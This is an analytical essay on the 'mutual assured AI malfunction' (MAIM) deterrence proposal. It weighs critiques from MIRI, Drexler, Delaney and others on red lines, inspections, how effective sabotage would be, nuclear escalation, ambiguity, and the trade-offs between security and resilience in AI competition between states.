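A state that fears a rival's AI project might try to wreck it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after Cold War mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to attacks unrelated to AI.

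Cold War deterrence relied on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of a strike before the dangerous system exists. Hendrycks and Khoja defended the idea in September 2025 and compared it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They argue that states would be tempted to sabotage each other's projects anyway, so it is safer to agree on escalation steps, discuss limits and allow inspections than to improvise in a panic.

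MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds MAIM weak on most of them. Three concern the red line, which must be clearly explainable, possible for other states to monitor, and impossible to avoid crossing if a state does what the others want to prevent. The other four are that the threatening state can carry out its threat, that it would do so, that the harm to the other state would outweigh its gain, and that the other state weighs harm against gain at all.

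Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at a large fleet of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI replies that the step from acceptable automated programming to a decisive advantage could be very short, leaving almost no time to react. A country could also approach the line in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years for that step, and that vague lines can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested that threat. This example is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, even if they had not known where the line was. But a fleet of AIs doing research inside a company's data center might look from outside like any other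 busy data center.

Inspections would help, and supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot see without inspections. It could threaten other targets to force inspections, but this would look a lot like blackmail.

The sabotage might also fail. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. AI developers save copies as they train and can restart from the last good one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds it implausible that deterrence could permanently halt AI progress, though it could slow the most advanced projects for a while. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) adds that a state that gives up its project for fear of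 sabotage loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful if it made racing slower and more expensive. That is a fair defense, but it makes MAIM a way to delay AI progress.

The most likely targets of a war to stop AI development also have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from doing something that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side were visibly pulling ahead, and they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

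Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. But by his own definitions, the first two steps are enough for a six-month delay, which would make the chance of that delay 42 percent. The figures are one person's judgments, but they leave a worrying 17 percent chance that the sabotage works and the United States does not back down.

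### Why ambiguity makes sabotage likelier and harder to aim

As an invented example, suppose a government would lose 100 units if it ignored a real bid for dominance and 10 if it sabotaged a project, whether or not the project was dangerous. Assuming sabotage works, it should sabotage any project it thinks is more than 10 percent likely to be a real bid. Suppose also that the evidence is so unclear that every large foreign project looks 15 percent likely to be one. The government would sabotage them all, and 85 of every 100 would not be real bids. If each act of sabotage lost it 20 units instead, it would sabotage none of them and miss the 15 real bids. Better evidence would let it tell the real bids from the other projects.

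AI Frontiers describes how American analysts might make such a mistake if they saw China stockpiling advanced chips and concluded that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. The opposite mistake is to miss a design breakthrough that requires no new chips. If officials think they would lose everything by missing a real threat, they will lean towards attacking, and a rival who understands this has a reason to attack first.

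Israel attacked Iran in 2025 without public proof that Iran had decided to build a bomb, and after the strikes nobody outside the country could say for certain where the enriched uranium was. An AI model's weights would be even harder to find, because copies can be kept in several countries at once. An attacker could bomb the chips needed to run the model, but if those chips were in ordinary data centers, the strikes would also hit computers that hospitals and banks use.

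In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, technology theorist Eric Drexler warns that what one country considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. Data center security is one example. Companies have good reason to guard their models against criminals and spies, but Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. In their view, a state that did so while refusing to negotiate would confirm its hostile intent. Delaney concludes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not want the strongest cybersecurity. That is a serious drawback, because weak security also makes it easier for criminals and smaller states to steal the models.

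Strong security also carries a risk. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became very hard to sabotage secretly, only the threat of missile attacks would remain. In a crisis, states would then have fewer options between doing nothing and starting a war.

Drexler would let states keep some secrets under a verification system that allows rivals to check compliance with agreed limits without learning how an AI system works. This is the most attractive form of AI ambiguity, but it depends on inspection tools that are not ready. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a plan that depends less on rivals. The United States would make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter hostile military uses of AI, without trying to win or slow the AI race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*,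 combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

Resilience is useful whatever a rival intends, and a state can pursue much of it openly. A fallback model is one example. It would not protect a country from a rival with a decisive lead, but it would give that rival less reason for alarm than a secret stock of chips would.
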